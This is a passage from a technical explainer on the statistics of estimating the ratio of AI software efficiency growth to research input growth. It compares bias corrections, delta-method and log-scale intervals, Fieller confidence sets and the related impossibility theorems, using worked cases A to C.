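| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 1.53 | 0.95 |

Once the cutoff is small, each tenfold reduction adds about 0.14 to the mean, so the mean grows without limit. The median hardly changes with the cutoff. For case B, the formula gives 1.14, which is close to the mean with a cutoff of 0.2, but nothing in the data justifies choosing that cutoff.

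In case A, the mean is 0.99 for any reasonable cutoff, because the tails are so thin that the cutoff would have to shrink by about 30,000 orders of magnitude to add 0.01 to the mean. The formula therefore describes the part of the distribution that an analyst could ever observe. Marsaglia calls such figures "practical" means and variances, and calculates them by ruling out denominators more than four standard errors below their true value. This works in case A, where zero is 5.75 standard errors away. In cases B and C, zero is less than four standard errors away, so the restriction still allows denominators near zero.

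Whether the ratio has a mean also depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. Guillot shows that if the estimates of both growth rates are independent, unbiased and log-normal, and therefore always positive, the ratio has a mean, which is $e^{\sigma^2}$ times the true ratio, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log of the denominator's estimate. For a log-normal variable, $e^{\sigma^2}$ equals $1 + cv_I^2$, so the second-order formula is exact, even in case C.

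Assuming normal rather than log-normal errors can lead to completely different conclusions about the mean of the ratio, even if both distributions have the same mean and standard error. This is because they differ in how likely the denominator is to fall near zero, and a handful of published growth rates is too few to estimate that probability. Log-normal errors are plausible if the estimation method can't return negative growth. A trend line fitted to noisy headcounts can return negative growth, so normal errors are more realistic in that case.

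### Reporting and combining ratios

Medians and other percentiles exist whatever the tails look like, so they are the natural way to summarise a simulated ratio. The mean is unreliable however many draws are simulated. In case B, 10,000 draws will typically include one with an absolute value of about 1,250 or more, which moves the mean by about 0.125 or more. With a million draws, the largest is about a hundred times bigger and moves the mean by the same amount.

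The standard deviation of the draws is even less stable. In case B it is typically a little over 20 with 10,000 draws and over 200 with a million. A reported standard error may therefore depend mainly on how many draws the analyst took. This may be true of the standard error of 17.4 that Erdil and colleagues obtained for US productivity, where the estimate of $r$ was 0.245. Discarding negative or extreme draws gives a more sensible standard error, but its value depends on the cutoff.

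The same caution applies to averaging $r$ across areas of software, such as language models, image recognition and game-playing programs. Suppose ten areas share the same true $r$, and their growth rates are as noisy as in case B, with independent errors. The average of the ten ratios still has the full bias of roughly 19%, and an extreme value in one area can dominate the average. It is better to average the growth rates first and divide once. This lowers the standard error of average input growth from 0.50 to 0.50/√10, or 0.16, which raises the denominator z-score to 7.3 and reduces the bias to about 2%.

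Pooling assumes that the areas have a common $r$. If they don't, the pooled ratio is an average of their different values, weighted toward areas with faster input growth. Reporting the areas separately or quoting their median avoids hiding such differences.

Another advantage of the median is that, for a positive ratio, the median of the inverse is the inverse of the median. This matters because some studies report how quickly research gets harder, $\beta$, instead of $r$. For US productivity, Bloom and colleagues put $\beta$ at about 3.1 assuming $\lambda = 1$, which makes $r$ about 0.32. The estimate of $1/r$ is $\hat g_I/\hat g_A$, which is also biased upwards, by $cv_A^2$, or about 7% in the running example. Averaging many estimates of $r$ would therefore overestimate $r$, while averaging estimates of $1/r$ and inverting the result would underestimate it.

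### Bias corrections and the known-sign estimator

The obvious remedy is to divide the estimate by the bias factor. With uncorrelated errors, this gives

$$\hat r_F = \frac{\hat r}{1 + s_I^2/\hat g_I^2} = \frac{\hat g_A\,\hat g_I}{\hat g_I^2 + s_I^2}$$

This is a version of the Fuller estimator from econometrics. It stays bounded when the denominator is near zero, because $s_I^2$ keeps the bottom of the fraction positive. However, it is biased towards zero when the denominator is very noisy.

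Statisticians have proposed several other corrections for ratios of sample means, but Franz leaves them out of a practical guide because they seem to do little better than the plain ratio in practice. The plain ratio has little bias if the denominator is precise, and otherwise the correction depends on a poorly estimated $cv_I$.

An exactly unbiased estimator does exist if the sign of the denominator is known. Andrews and Armstrong (2015), in *Unbiased Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Known First-Stage Sign*, derived it for instrumental variables, an econometric method for estimating causal effects that, in its simplest form, also divides one noisy coefficient by another. The difficulty is that $1/\hat g_I$ is a biased estimate of $1/g_I$. If $\hat g_I$ is normal with a known standard error and $g_I$ is positive, an unbiased estimate of $1/g_I$ is

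$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{s_I}\,\frac{1-\Phi(\hat z)}{\phi(\hat z)}, \qquad \hat z = \frac{\hat g_I}{s_I}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With independent errors, multiplying $\hat\tau$ by $\hat g_A$ gives an unbiased estimate of $r$. With correlated errors, the analyst first subtracts the part of $\hat g_A$ that moves with $\hat g_I$ and then adds back a constant:

$$\hat r_U = \hat\tau\left(\hat g_A - \frac{s_{AI}}{s_I^2}\,\hat g_I\right) + \frac{s_{AI}}{s_I^2}$$

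Andrews and Armstrong prove that this is the only unbiased estimator, apart from ones that add random noise, that uses just the two estimates and their known errors. For the running example, the three methods give:

| Estimator | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fuller | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Known-sign unbiased | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The assumption about the sign is reasonable for AI research because spending and staff at the leading labs have clearly been growing. The interval in case C includes negative growth because growth is poorly measured. Andrews and Armstrong cite a proof by Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter that without the sign assumption, no estimator can be unbiased in either its mean or its median.

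Knowing the sign doesn't remove the heavy tails. Andrews and Armstrong also prove that every unbiased estimator of the ratio has infinite variance. The extreme estimates occur when the estimated denominator has the wrong sign. If a team in case C measured input growth at −0.35, the plain ratio would be −3.14 and the unbiased estimate 3.09. The unbiased estimate has the right sign but is more than three times the true value, and it grows very rapidly as measured input growth becomes more negative. The estimator is right on average only because these large values offset the many estimates that are too low.

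In Andrews and Armstrong's simulations, the unbiased estimator was less spread out than the plain ratio, and Fuller's estimator was less spread out than either, but Fuller's generally had the largest median bias of the three. An analyst who wants small typical errors might therefore choose Fuller's, while one who wants an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would do better with the plain ratio.

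The choice of estimator can matter less than it does in the table. Andrews and Armstrong reanalysed a study of how Huguenot refugees affected textile productivity in Prussia. In the version with the weakest denominator, which had a z-score of about 1.9 (between cases B and C), the plain ratio was 3.48, the unbiased estimate 3.24 and Fuller's 3.17. The plain and unbiased estimates differed by less than half the conventional standard error. In the version with the strongest denominator, which had a z-score of 3.9, all three rounded to 0.07.

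In case A, the corrections change the feedback parameter $r$ much less than choosing a different measure of research input does. In case C, they lower $r$ from 0.96 to 0.76 or 0.70 without any new data. The median-based argument for leaving it at 0.96 is also weak, because negative denominators have shifted the median away from the true value. When the denominator is this imprecise, no single number summarizes the evidence well, and the analyst should report an interval.

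## The delta-method interval

The most common interval for a ratio comes from the delta method, which finds the standard error of a function of noisy estimates by replacing the function with a straight-line approximation. Most statistics packages have a command for it.

### Deriving the formula

Raising $g_A$ by a small amount changes the ratio $g_A/g_I$ by $1/g_I$ times that amount. Raising $g_I$ by a small amount changes it by $-g_A/g_I^2$ times that amount. Adding the effects of the two errors gives the first-order Taylor expansion:

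$$\hat r \approx r + \frac{1}{g_I}\,e_A - \frac{g_A}{g_I^2}\,e_I = r + \frac{e_A - r e_I}{g_I}$$

The exact error in $\hat r$ has the same numerator, but its denominator is the estimate $\hat g_I$. The approximation therefore consists of replacing estimated input growth with true input growth in the denominator, which leaves a weighted sum of two errors. If the errors are jointly normal, so is the sum, and its variance is

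$$s_r^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + r^2 s_I^2 - 2 r s_{AI}}{g_I^2}$$

The true rates are unknown, so the analyst substitutes their estimates and reports $\hat r \pm 1.96\,s_r$ as a 95% interval. When the rates come from a regression, Lye and Hirschberg's *Ratios of Parameters* replaces 1.96 with a critical value from the $t$ distribution. With five degrees of freedom, that value is 2.57, which makes the interval 31% wider.

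Ratsimalahelo (2024), in *Re examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters*, writes the same variance as $G'\Sigma G$, where $G$ is the vector of the ratio's partial derivatives and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates. This form also works when the denominator combines several estimates, such as compute growth, staff growth and the weight on compute.

### What each term does

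The term $s_A^2$ is the contribution of errors in efficiency growth. Errors in input growth contribute $r^2 s_I^2$, so they matter more when $r$ is large. Dividing by $g_I^2$ means that the same errors do less damage when growth is fast: doubling both growth rates while keeping their standard errors would halve $s_r$. For the running example, with uncorrelated errors, the formula gives:

| Case | $s_r$ | Share of variance from $g_A$ | 95% interval for $r$ |
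|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 71% | 0.35 to 1.56 |
| B | 0.49 | 28% | −0.01 to 1.92 |
| C | 0.64 | 17% | −0.29 to 2.21 |

The shares show which measurement to improve. In case A, halving $s_A$ would cut $s_r$ from 0.31 to 0.21. In case C, halving $s_A$ would cut $s_r$ only from 0.64 to 0.60, while halving $s_I$ would cut it to 0.39.

The covariance term can make the interval much narrower. Hirschberg and Lye (2011), in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations*, estimate the unemployment rate at which Australian inflation would hold steady as a ratio of two regression coefficients, 1.328/0.246, or 5.40%. The denominator is 2.2 standard errors from zero, much as in case B, but the errors in the two coefficients have a correlation of about 0.97 and largely cancel in the ratio. The delta-method interval is 3.12% to 7.68%. Without the covariance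 term, it would be about −2.8% to 13.6%.

In case B of the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to 0.24 to 1.67, and a correlation of −0.5 would widen it to −0.20 to 2.12.

### The geometry

The interval can be pictured on a graph with input growth on the horizontal axis and efficiency growth on the vertical axis. The two estimates form a single point, and $\hat r$ is the slope of the line from the origin through that point. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) points out that the ratio is also the height of this line where input growth equals 1.

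Hirschberg and Lye (2010), in *A Geometric Comparison of the Delta and Fieller Confidence Intervals*, showed how to find the delta-method interval from an ellipse around the point. The ellipse's width and height match the 95% intervals of the two growth rates. In case B, it runs from 0.17 to 2.13 horizontally and from 0.51 to 1.69 vertically. Correlated errors tilt it. Hirschberg and Lye's later paper, *Inverting the indirect*, defines the interval's limits algebraically as the largest and smallest values that the straight-line approximation takes on the ellipse.

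Setting the approximation equal to some value $\delta$ gives the line

$$g_A = \hat r\, g_I + (\delta - \hat r)\,\hat g_I$$

Every such line has slope $\hat r$, so it is parallel to the line through the origin and the estimate. The two limits correspond to the lines that are tangent to the ellipse, one above and one below. In case B, these tangents pass 1.11 above and below the estimate. Dividing this distance by 1.15 gives the interval's half-width, 0.96.

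An ellipse has a finite size, so the two parallel tangents always exist and the interval is always finite. The ellipse is also symmetric about its centre, so the tangents are equally far from the estimate and the interval is symmetric. Both properties hold wherever the ellipse lies, even in case C, where it crosses the vertical axis (where input growth is zero and the ratio is infinite). Fieller's method instead uses tangents through the origin, which can become vertical.

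*A graphic comparison of the Fieller and Delta intervals* (Hirschberg and Lye, 2017) gives an example with simulated blood-pressure data. The ratio of two group means was 0.53, and the 99% delta-method interval was −0.66 to 1.72. Fieller's method gave no upper limit.

### Where the straight line fails

The exact error in $\hat r$ is the straight-line error multiplied by $g_I/\hat g_I$. If a team underestimates input growth by one standard error, this multiplier is 1.21 in case A, 1.77 in case B and 2.56 in case C. The straight-line approximation is tolerable in case A and poor in cases B and C.

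The straight-line approximation fails completely when input growth is near zero. The line passes smoothly through zero input growth, but the true curve goes to infinity on one side and minus infinity on the other. In the earlier example of a team that measured input growth at −0.35, the line gives a ratio of 2.20 instead of −3.14.

The standard error $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the straight-line approximation to $\hat r$. The standard deviation of $\hat r$ itself doesn't exist when the errors are normal, and $s_r$ describes the spread of $\hat r$ well only when input growth is many standard errors from zero. Ratsimalahelo considers normality of the ratio a strong assumption even when both estimates are normal, and extends the delta method with a correction for skewness.

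Substituting estimates for the true rates also ties the interval's width to its position. In case B, a team that overestimates input growth by one standard error gets an interval of 0.13 to 1.20, while a team that underestimates it by the same amount gets −1.01 to 4.40. Intervals that are too low are also too narrow, so an interval that misses the true $r$ usually lies below it.

Forcing the interval to be symmetric also puts its limits in the wrong places. *Joint Evaluation of Benefit and Risk in Ophthalmic Studies* (Atlas, Nair and Ahn) simulated the ratio of patients who benefit from an eye device to patients who are harmed. With samples of 50, the ratios were heavily skewed to the right. The delta method gave an interval of 0.99 to 9.06, while a bootstrap, which follows the skew, gave 2.58 to 14.33. With samples of 500, the two intervals nearly matched.

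Case B has a lower limit of −0.01 for the same reason. The feedback parameter $r$ can be zero only if efficiency growth is zero, and the 95% interval for efficiency growth excludes zero. The data are therefore strong evidence that $r$ isn't zero, but the delta-method interval for $r$ includes zero because it has to be symmetric around the estimate.

### The interval on the log scale

Applying the delta method to $\ln r$ avoids negative limits. Since $\ln \hat r = \ln \hat g_A - \ln \hat g_I$, and the derivative of $\ln x$ is $1/x$,

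$$\ln \hat r \approx \ln r + \frac{e_A}{g_A} - \frac{e_I}{g_I}$$

The variance of the right-hand side is

$$s_{\ln r}^2 = \frac{s_A^2}{g_A^2} + \frac{s_I^2}{g_I^2} - \frac{2 s_{AI}}{g_A g_I}$$

Taking exponentials of the limits for $\ln r$ gives an interval for $r$:

$$\hat r\, e^{-1.96\, s_{\ln r}} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat r\, e^{1.96\, s_{\ln r}}$$

The analyst divides the estimate by a factor to get the lower limit and multiplies it by the same factor to get the upper limit. The factor is 1.89 in case A, which gives an interval of 0.51 to 1.80. In case B, a factor of 2.73 gives 0.35 to 2.62, and in case C, a factor of 3.70 gives 0.26 to 3.54.

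A log-scale delta interval suits a ratio of two positive growth rates, because overestimating the ratio by a factor of two is as large a mistake as underestimating it by a factor of two. Ratios of event rates in epidemiology have the same structure, and Wong (2013) compares methods for them, including log-scale delta intervals.

The log-scale standard error is $s_r/\hat r$, the relative standard error of the raw method. When it is small, the two intervals almost coincide, because $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$. The raw interval includes zero when the relative standard error exceeds 1/1.96, or about 0.510, as it does in case B, where it is 0.513.

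The log scale doesn't solve the problem of a denominator near zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a negative estimate has no logarithm, so about 5% of teams in case C would get no interval. The approximation is also poor well before that point. If input growth in case B is at its lower limit of 0.17 and efficiency growth is measured correctly, the true ratio is 6.8 times the estimate, but the log approximation implies only 2.3 times. In case C, the data are consistent with input growth arbitrarily close to zero, so they provide no basis for an upper limit of 3.54.

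A log-scale interval can't serve as evidence that $r$ is positive, because the analyst already assumes this by using a log scale, which excludes zero and negative values.

Guillot proposes a variant that treats each published estimate as the mean of a log-normal distribution and takes percentiles of the resulting ratio. This gives intervals of 0.50 to 1.75 in case A, 0.38 to 2.65 in case B and 0.32 to 3.66 in case C. In case C, the variant raises the centre of the interval, measured in logs, from 0.96 to 1.08. But if the two estimates are log-normal and unbiased, the median estimate of $r$ is already about 13% too high, so a correction should lower the interval instead. The plain log-scale interval is simpler and avoids this error.

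### Intervals for $r$ and for $1/r$

With $\lambda$ set to 1, the $\beta$ that Bloom and colleagues report estimates $1/r$. Comparing it with estimates of $r$ requires converting the interval too, but taking reciprocals of the endpoints of a raw delta-method interval for $1/r$ doesn't give the raw delta-method interval for $r$.

Write $h$ for 1.96 times the relative standard error, which is the same for $r$ and $1/r$. The raw interval for $r$ is $\hat r(1 \pm h)$ and the raw interval for $1/r$ is $(1 \pm h)/\hat r$. Inverting the limits for $1/r$ gives

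$$\frac{\hat r}{1+h} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\hat r}{1-h}$$

Converting the raw interval for $1/r$ into an interval for $r$ gives limits that are $1/(1-h^2)$ times the raw limits for $r$. If $h$ is 0.1, the difference is 1%. In case A, $h$ is 0.63 and the difference is 67%. The raw interval for $1/r$ in case A is 0.38 to 1.71, which converts to 0.59 to 2.61 for $r$. The raw interval for $r$ from the same data is 0.35 to 1.56.

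This can change a conclusion about the threshold. Suppose an estimate of $r$ is 2, with the same relative precision as in case A. The raw interval for $r$ is 0.73 to 3.27, which includes 1, but the raw interval for $1/r$ is 0.18 to 0.82, which does not. From the same estimate, an analyst working with $r$ would report that progress might fade under full automation, while one working with $\beta$ would report that it would accelerate.

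The conflict disappears on the log scale because $\ln(1/r) = -\ln r$. In case A, the interval for $1/r$ is 0.55 to 1.97, and inverting it gives the same interval for $r$ as before, 0.51 to 1.80. For the hypothetical estimate of 2, the log-scale interval is 1.06 to 3.77, which excludes 1 whether the analyst uses $r$ or $1/r$.

If a study reports only raw intervals, the more reliable one is usually the one whose denominator is the more precise growth rate. In case A, input growth has the smaller relative standard error, so the raw interval for $r$ is the better choice. In cases B and C, efficiency growth has the smaller relative standard error, so the raw interval for $1/r$ is better. In case C, the interval for $1/r$ is −0.32 to 2.41. For a positive $r$, this means any value above 0.41, with no upper limit, whereas the raw interval for $r$ stops at 2.21.

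## The Fieller interval

In case C, the delta-method interval for $r$ has an upper limit of 2.21, although the same data are consistent with zero input growth and therefore with an arbitrarily large $r$. Edgar Fieller developed an interval without this defect in papers published between 1932 and 1954. To construct it, the analyst tests each possible value of $r$ separately, without approximating the ratio or dividing by input growth.

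### Deriving the interval from a test

An analyst can turn any test into a confidence set by applying it to every possible value of the parameter and keeping the values it doesn't reject. If the test wrongly rejects the true value 5% of the time, the set contains the true value the other 95% of the time.

If $r$ is the true ratio, then $g_A - r g_I = 0$. For any fixed candidate $r$, the estimate $\hat g_A - r\hat g_I$ is a weighted sum of two normal variables, so it is normal too. Dividing it by its standard deviation gives

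$$T(r) = \frac{\hat g_A - r\,\hat g_I}{\sqrt{s_A^2 - 2 r s_{AI} + r^2 s_I^2}}$$

When $r$ is the true ratio, $T(r)$ has a standard normal distribution, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of samples. The Fieller set contains every $r$ for which $T(r)$ lies in that range.

In case B, input growth has a standard error of 0.50. For $r = 0.2$, the numerator of $T$ is 0.87 and the denominator is 0.32, so $T$ is 2.75 and the test rejects 0.2. For $r = 3$, $T$ is −2.35/1.53, or −1.54, so 3 stays in the confidence set. For $r = 10$, $T$ is −2.08, so the test rejects 10.

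At the true ratio, the distribution of $T$ doesn't depend on the growth rates, so statisticians call $T$ a pivot. The delta method relies on $(\hat r - r)/s_r$, which isn't a pivot because its distribution depends on how far input growth is from zero.

There is no need to test the candidates one by one. Squaring $|T(r)| \le z$, with $z = 1.96$, and collecting powers of $r$ gives a quadratic inequality:

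$$c_2 r^2 - 2c_1 r + c_0 \le 0$$

$$c_2 = \hat g_I^2 - z^2 s_I^2, \qquad c_1 = \hat g_A \hat g_I - z^2 s_{AI}, \qquad c_0 = \hat g_A^2 - z^2 s_A^2$$

The boundaries of the set are the two roots,

$$r = \frac{c_1 \pm \sqrt{c_1^2 - c_2 c_0}}{c_2}$$

### The three shapes

The sign of $c_2$ determines whether the set is an ordinary interval. The coefficient is positive when the denominator z-score exceeds 1.96, meaning input growth differs significantly from zero. The parabola then opens upwards, and the values that satisfy the inequality lie between the roots.

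If $c_2$ is negative, the parabola opens downwards, and the values that satisfy the inequality lie outside the roots. The set then consists of two half-lines with the rejected values between them.

If $c_2$ is negative and $c_1^2$ is no greater than $c_2 c_0$, the parabola never rises above zero. The test then rejects no value of the ratio, so the confidence set is the whole real line. With uncorrelated errors, this happens when the squared z-scores of the two growth rates add up to 3.84 or less.

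The set is never empty, because $T$ is zero at $\hat r$ and the test can't reject the estimate itself. In the running example, $c_1$ is 1.265 and $c_0$ is 0.864 in every case, and only $c_2$ changes:

| Case | $c_2$ | Fieller set | Delta-method interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.169 | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.35 to 1.56 |
| B | 0.362 | 0.36 to 6.63 | −0.01 to 1.92 |
| C | −0.560 | below −4.84, or above 0.32 | −0.29 to 2.21 |

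All three sets include 1, so we cannot tell in any of the cases whether $r$ is above the threshold. In case B, the Fieller interval extends 0.60 below the estimate of 0.96 and 5.67 above it. The interval excludes zero, as it should when efficiency growth is significantly positive.

For uncorrelated errors, the limits can be rewritten in a form that resembles the delta method:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\hat r \pm \frac{1.96}{\hat g_I}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\,s_A^2 + \hat r^2 s_I^2}\,\right], \qquad \gamma = \left(\frac{1.96\, s_I}{\hat g_I}\right)^2$$

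Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the delta-method interval exactly. It is 0.12 in case A, where the two intervals are similar, and 0.73 in case B, where they are not. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the upper limit goes to infinity:

| $s_I$ | Denominator z-score | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.36 to 6.6 |
| 0.55 | 2.09 | 0.35 to 15 |
| 0.58 | 1.98 | 0.34 to 83 |
| 0.60 | 1.92 | below −42, or above 0.34 |
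| 0.70 | 1.64 | below −4.8, or above 0.32 |

The lower limit barely changes. An upper limit in the dozens therefore shows little except that the denominator is only just significant. Franz recalculated the limits for a published ratio of this kind and got an upper limit of 498, while every other method he tried gave less than 10.

The shape also depends on the confidence level. The 80% set in case C is an ordinary interval, from 0.46 to 4.42, because input growth is significant at that level. The 99% set in case B is unbounded because the z-score of 2.30 is below the critical value of 2.58.

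Correlation between the errors moves the limits but doesn't affect $c_2$, so it can't make an unbounded set bounded. In case B, the interval is 0.49 to 4.91 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.29 to 8.29 with a correlation of −0.5.

### What two half-lines mean

The set in case C looks strange because it includes 5, 500 and −500 but not 0. It has this shape because the interval for input growth, −0.22 to 2.52, contains zero. If true input growth is near zero, $r$ is a large positive number when growth is slightly positive and a large negative number when it is slightly negative. The data are consistent with both possibilities, but they rule out values of $r$ near zero because efficiency growth is clearly positive.

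The set is simpler in terms of $1/r$, for which it is a single interval from −0.21 to 3.13. Values of $1/r$ just below and just above zero correspond to the far ends of the two half-lines. Unlike a raw delta-method interval, a Fieller set for $r$ always inverts to the Fieller set for $1/r$, because $g_A - r g_I = 0$ and $g_I - g_A/r = 0$ are the same hypothesis.

Input and efficiency at the leading labs have both clearly been growing, so an analyst can reasonably take $r$ to be positive and discard the negative half-line. Coverage stays at 95%, since discarding impossible values never discards the true one. Cases A and B don't change. In case C, every $r$ above 0.32 remains, so the data provide a lower limit but no upper limit.

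Even a lower limit requires a reasonably precise numerator. If the standard error of efficiency growth in case C were 0.60 instead of 0.30, neither growth rate would be significant. The test would reject only values between −4.45 and −0.07, so the confidence set would include every positive $r$. If the standard error were above about 1.03, the set would include every real number.

### The geometric construction

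Von Luxburg and Franz show that the same limits come from the graph used for the delta method, which has input growth on the horizontal axis and an ellipse around the estimate. The limits for $r$ are the slopes of the two tangents to the ellipse that pass through the origin, whereas the delta method uses two parallel tangents.

In case B, the upper tangent touches the ellipse where input growth is 0.17 and efficiency growth is 1.15, which gives a slope of 6.63. The upper limit therefore corresponds to input growth at the bottom of its own interval and efficiency growth close to its estimate. The lower tangent touches it where input growth is 1.65 and efficiency growth is 0.60, which gives a slope of 0.36.

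The position of the ellipse determines the shape of the set:

- If the ellipse lies entirely to one side of the vertical axis, the tangents enclose a wedge of ordinary slopes and the set is an interval.
- If it crosses the vertical axis without containing the origin, the wedge includes the vertical line, whose slope is infinite, and the set is two half-lines.
- If it contains the origin, no tangent passes through the origin. Every line through the origin then crosses the ellipse, and the set is the whole line.

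The ellipse contains the true pair of growth rates in only about 85% of samples, but the wedge contains the true ratio $r$ in 95%. The wedge contains $r$ whenever the ellipse meets the line through the origin with slope $r$. The true pair lies on this line, but the ellipse can miss the pair and still meet the line elsewhere. The 95% coverage follows from projecting the plane along the line. The whole line, including the true pair, projects to a single point, and the ellipse projects to an interval. The ellipse's size makes this a 95% confidence interval for the point, and the interval contains the point exactly when the line meets the ellipse.

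Von Luxburg and Franz also replace the ellipse with a rectangle, which requires much less information but gives a cruder set. The sides of the rectangle are separate confidence intervals for the two growth rates. Drawing tangents to the rectangle amounts to dividing one interval by the other. For positive growth rates, the lower limit is the smallest numerator over the largest denominator, and the upper limit is the largest numerator over the smallest denominator. Analysts often do this without justification. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that dividing two 95% intervals gives a set with at least 90% coverage, and that dividing two 97.5% intervals gives at least 95%.

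The guarantee holds for any error distribution and any correlation, but the sets are wide. In case A, dividing 97.5% intervals gives 0.27 to 2.53, compared with Fieller's 0.43 to 1.74. In case B, the upper limit rises from 6.63 to about 60.

The rectangle is most useful for skewed published intervals, because the ellipse is the wrong shape for them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate efficiency growth with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61. Dividing this interval by the one for input growth in case A, 0.76 to 1.54, gives an $r$ between 0.43 and 4.8 with at least 90% confidence.

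### Why a valid method must sometimes give unbounded sets

The 95% describes the Fieller procedure over many samples, so a 95% confidence set can cover the whole line even though such a set always contains the true value. The bounded sets miss the true value often enough to bring the overall rate down to 95%. Franz mentions a proposal by Min Tsao and Gene Hwang to report a confidence of 100% whenever the set is the whole line.

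No method that always gives a bounded interval can keep its coverage if the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* (Koschat, 1987) proves this for the ratio of two normal means. It also shows that, within a large class of sensible procedures, Fieller's is the only one with exact coverage. *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves a similar result for a wider family of problems, including regressions whose explanatory variables contain measurement error. In these problems, no interval has both a finite average length and a confidence level above zero.

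Dufour (1997) generalised these results in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*. To apply his argument to growth rates, suppose true input growth is 0.0001 a year. Then $r$ is 1 if efficiency growth is also 0.0001, 100 if it is 0.01, and −100 if it is −0.01. With standard errors of 0.30 and 0.50, the data have almost the same distribution in all three cases. A procedure with 95% coverage must include the true $r$ in 95% of samples in each case. Because the distributions are so similar, it must therefore include each of the three values in about 95% of samples, whichever case is true.

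With smaller growth rates, the same argument applies to a million or any other number. A valid set must therefore be unbounded in about 95% of samples when both growth rates are zero or close to zero. A procedure that always gives bounded sets has zero coverage in the worst case, whatever its nominal level. Dufour points out that corrected standard errors and bootstrapping can't solve the problem if the resulting intervals are still always bounded.

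A valid procedure must also produce some unbounded sets when growth is fast, because with normal errors any sample that could arise when growth is near zero could also arise when growth is fast, though perhaps very rarely. The Fieller set is unbounded exactly when measured input growth is not significantly different from zero. If the true growth rates equal the estimates in the running example, the probability of this is about 1 in 13,000 in case A, 37% in case B and 62% in case C.

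"Zero coverage" refers to the worst case over all possible growth rates. The delta method can still be accurate when input growth is many standard errors from zero, but the analyst has to know that it is. A larger sample helps for any given growth rate, but Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that the worst case remains zero at any fixed sample size, because some growth rates will always be too small to detect with that sample.

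Analysts can also lose coverage by using Fieller's method selectively. If they publish an estimate only when its confidence set is bounded, they are in effect using a procedure that never gives unbounded sets, and Franz warns that the coverage of such a procedure can be arbitrarily low. They should therefore report estimates of $r$ that have no upper limit alongside the others.

### When input growth has a known floor

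The impossibility theorems don't apply if input growth can't be arbitrarily close to zero. Knowing only that growth is positive isn't enough, because it could still be tiny, and a valid confidence set would still need to have no upper limit in some samples. The analyst needs a specific floor, such as growth of at least 0.5 a year.

If the denominator is at least $f$, the ratio can't exceed $g_A/f$. In the running example, the upper confidence limit for efficiency growth is 1.69, with a 2.5% chance of error. If $f$ is 0.5, the upper limit for $r$ is 3.38. The lower Fieller limit also has a 2.5% chance of error, so the two limits together give an interval with at least 95% coverage. In case C, this interval runs from 0.32 to 3.38.

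The upper limit is no more reliable than the floor, and halving the floor doubles the limit. Of the research input measures discussed earlier, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew most slowly, at 0.21 a year. Using that rate as the floor raises the upper limit to 8.0. The analyst should choose the floor before seeing the result, since a floor chosen to produce a convenient interval provides no guarantee.

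Without the assumption of normal errors, a floor has to be much higher to be useful. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) constructs bounded intervals from a floor on the denominator and limits on the spread of the data, using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The construction works only up to a maximum confidence level, which in the notation used here is at best

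$$1 - \frac{2 s_I^2}{f^2}$$

Reaching 95% therefore requires a floor of at least 6.3 standard errors. In case A that is 1.26, which is higher than the estimate of input growth. The limit disappears if every observation in the denominator, not just the average, is above some known positive value.

### Growth rates fitted to short series

So far, the standard errors have been known. If each growth rate is the slope of a trend line fitted to a few annual observations, the analyst has to estimate the standard errors from the same observations, and the critical value of 1.96 is too small.

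When efficiency and input have been measured on the same dates, there is a simple exact solution. For each candidate $r$, the analyst forms a new series,

$$z_t(r) = \ln A_t - r \ln I_t$$

and fits a trend line to it. If the candidate is the true ratio, the growth in the two series cancels and the new one has no trend. The analyst keeps the candidate if the slope isn't significantly different from zero. When the deviations from trend are normal and unrelated from one date to the next, the slope divided by its standard error follows a Student $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of dates. The limits come from the same quadratic, with the $t$ critical value in place of 1.96. Fitting the combined series also accounts for any correlation between the two sets of deviations on the same date.

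If the growth rates come from different dates or from series of different lengths, the deviations no longer pair up, and the $t$ distribution is generally only an approximation.

The larger critical values have a big effect on short series:

| Annual observations | Critical value | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 1.96 | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.36 to 6.63 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 0.27 to 2.12 | below −7.91, or above 0.24 |
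| 4 | 4.30 | −0.17 to 4.52 | whole line |

<br>

The entry for case B with four observations is slightly simplified, because the test still rejects a narrow range of negative values, from −0.47 to −0.29. It rejects no positive $r$, so four years of data at that precision provide no information about a positive $r$.

### Ratios of trend slopes with serial correlation

Deviations from a trend usually persist. A lab whose staff is above trend in one quarter is likely to be above it in the next, so neighbouring observations share some information and ordinary standard errors are too small. *Estimation and Inference of Linear Trend Slope Ratios* (Vogelsang and Nawaz, 2015) develops Fieller intervals that allow for this persistence, in order to estimate how fast the lower atmosphere has warmed relative to the Earth's surface. For the feedback parameter, log efficiency and log research input would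 replace the two temperature series.

They compare three estimators of the ratio: the coefficient from regressing log efficiency on log input, the ratio of the two trend slopes, and the regression estimate minus an estimate of its bias. The regression is biased because the input series contains noise as well as trend, and the noise usually pulls the coefficient away from the ratio of the trends.

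In their simulations, the true ratio is 2 and each series has 50 observations. The settings imply a standard error of roughly 0.02 for the denominator's slope, which gives the approximate z-scores below:

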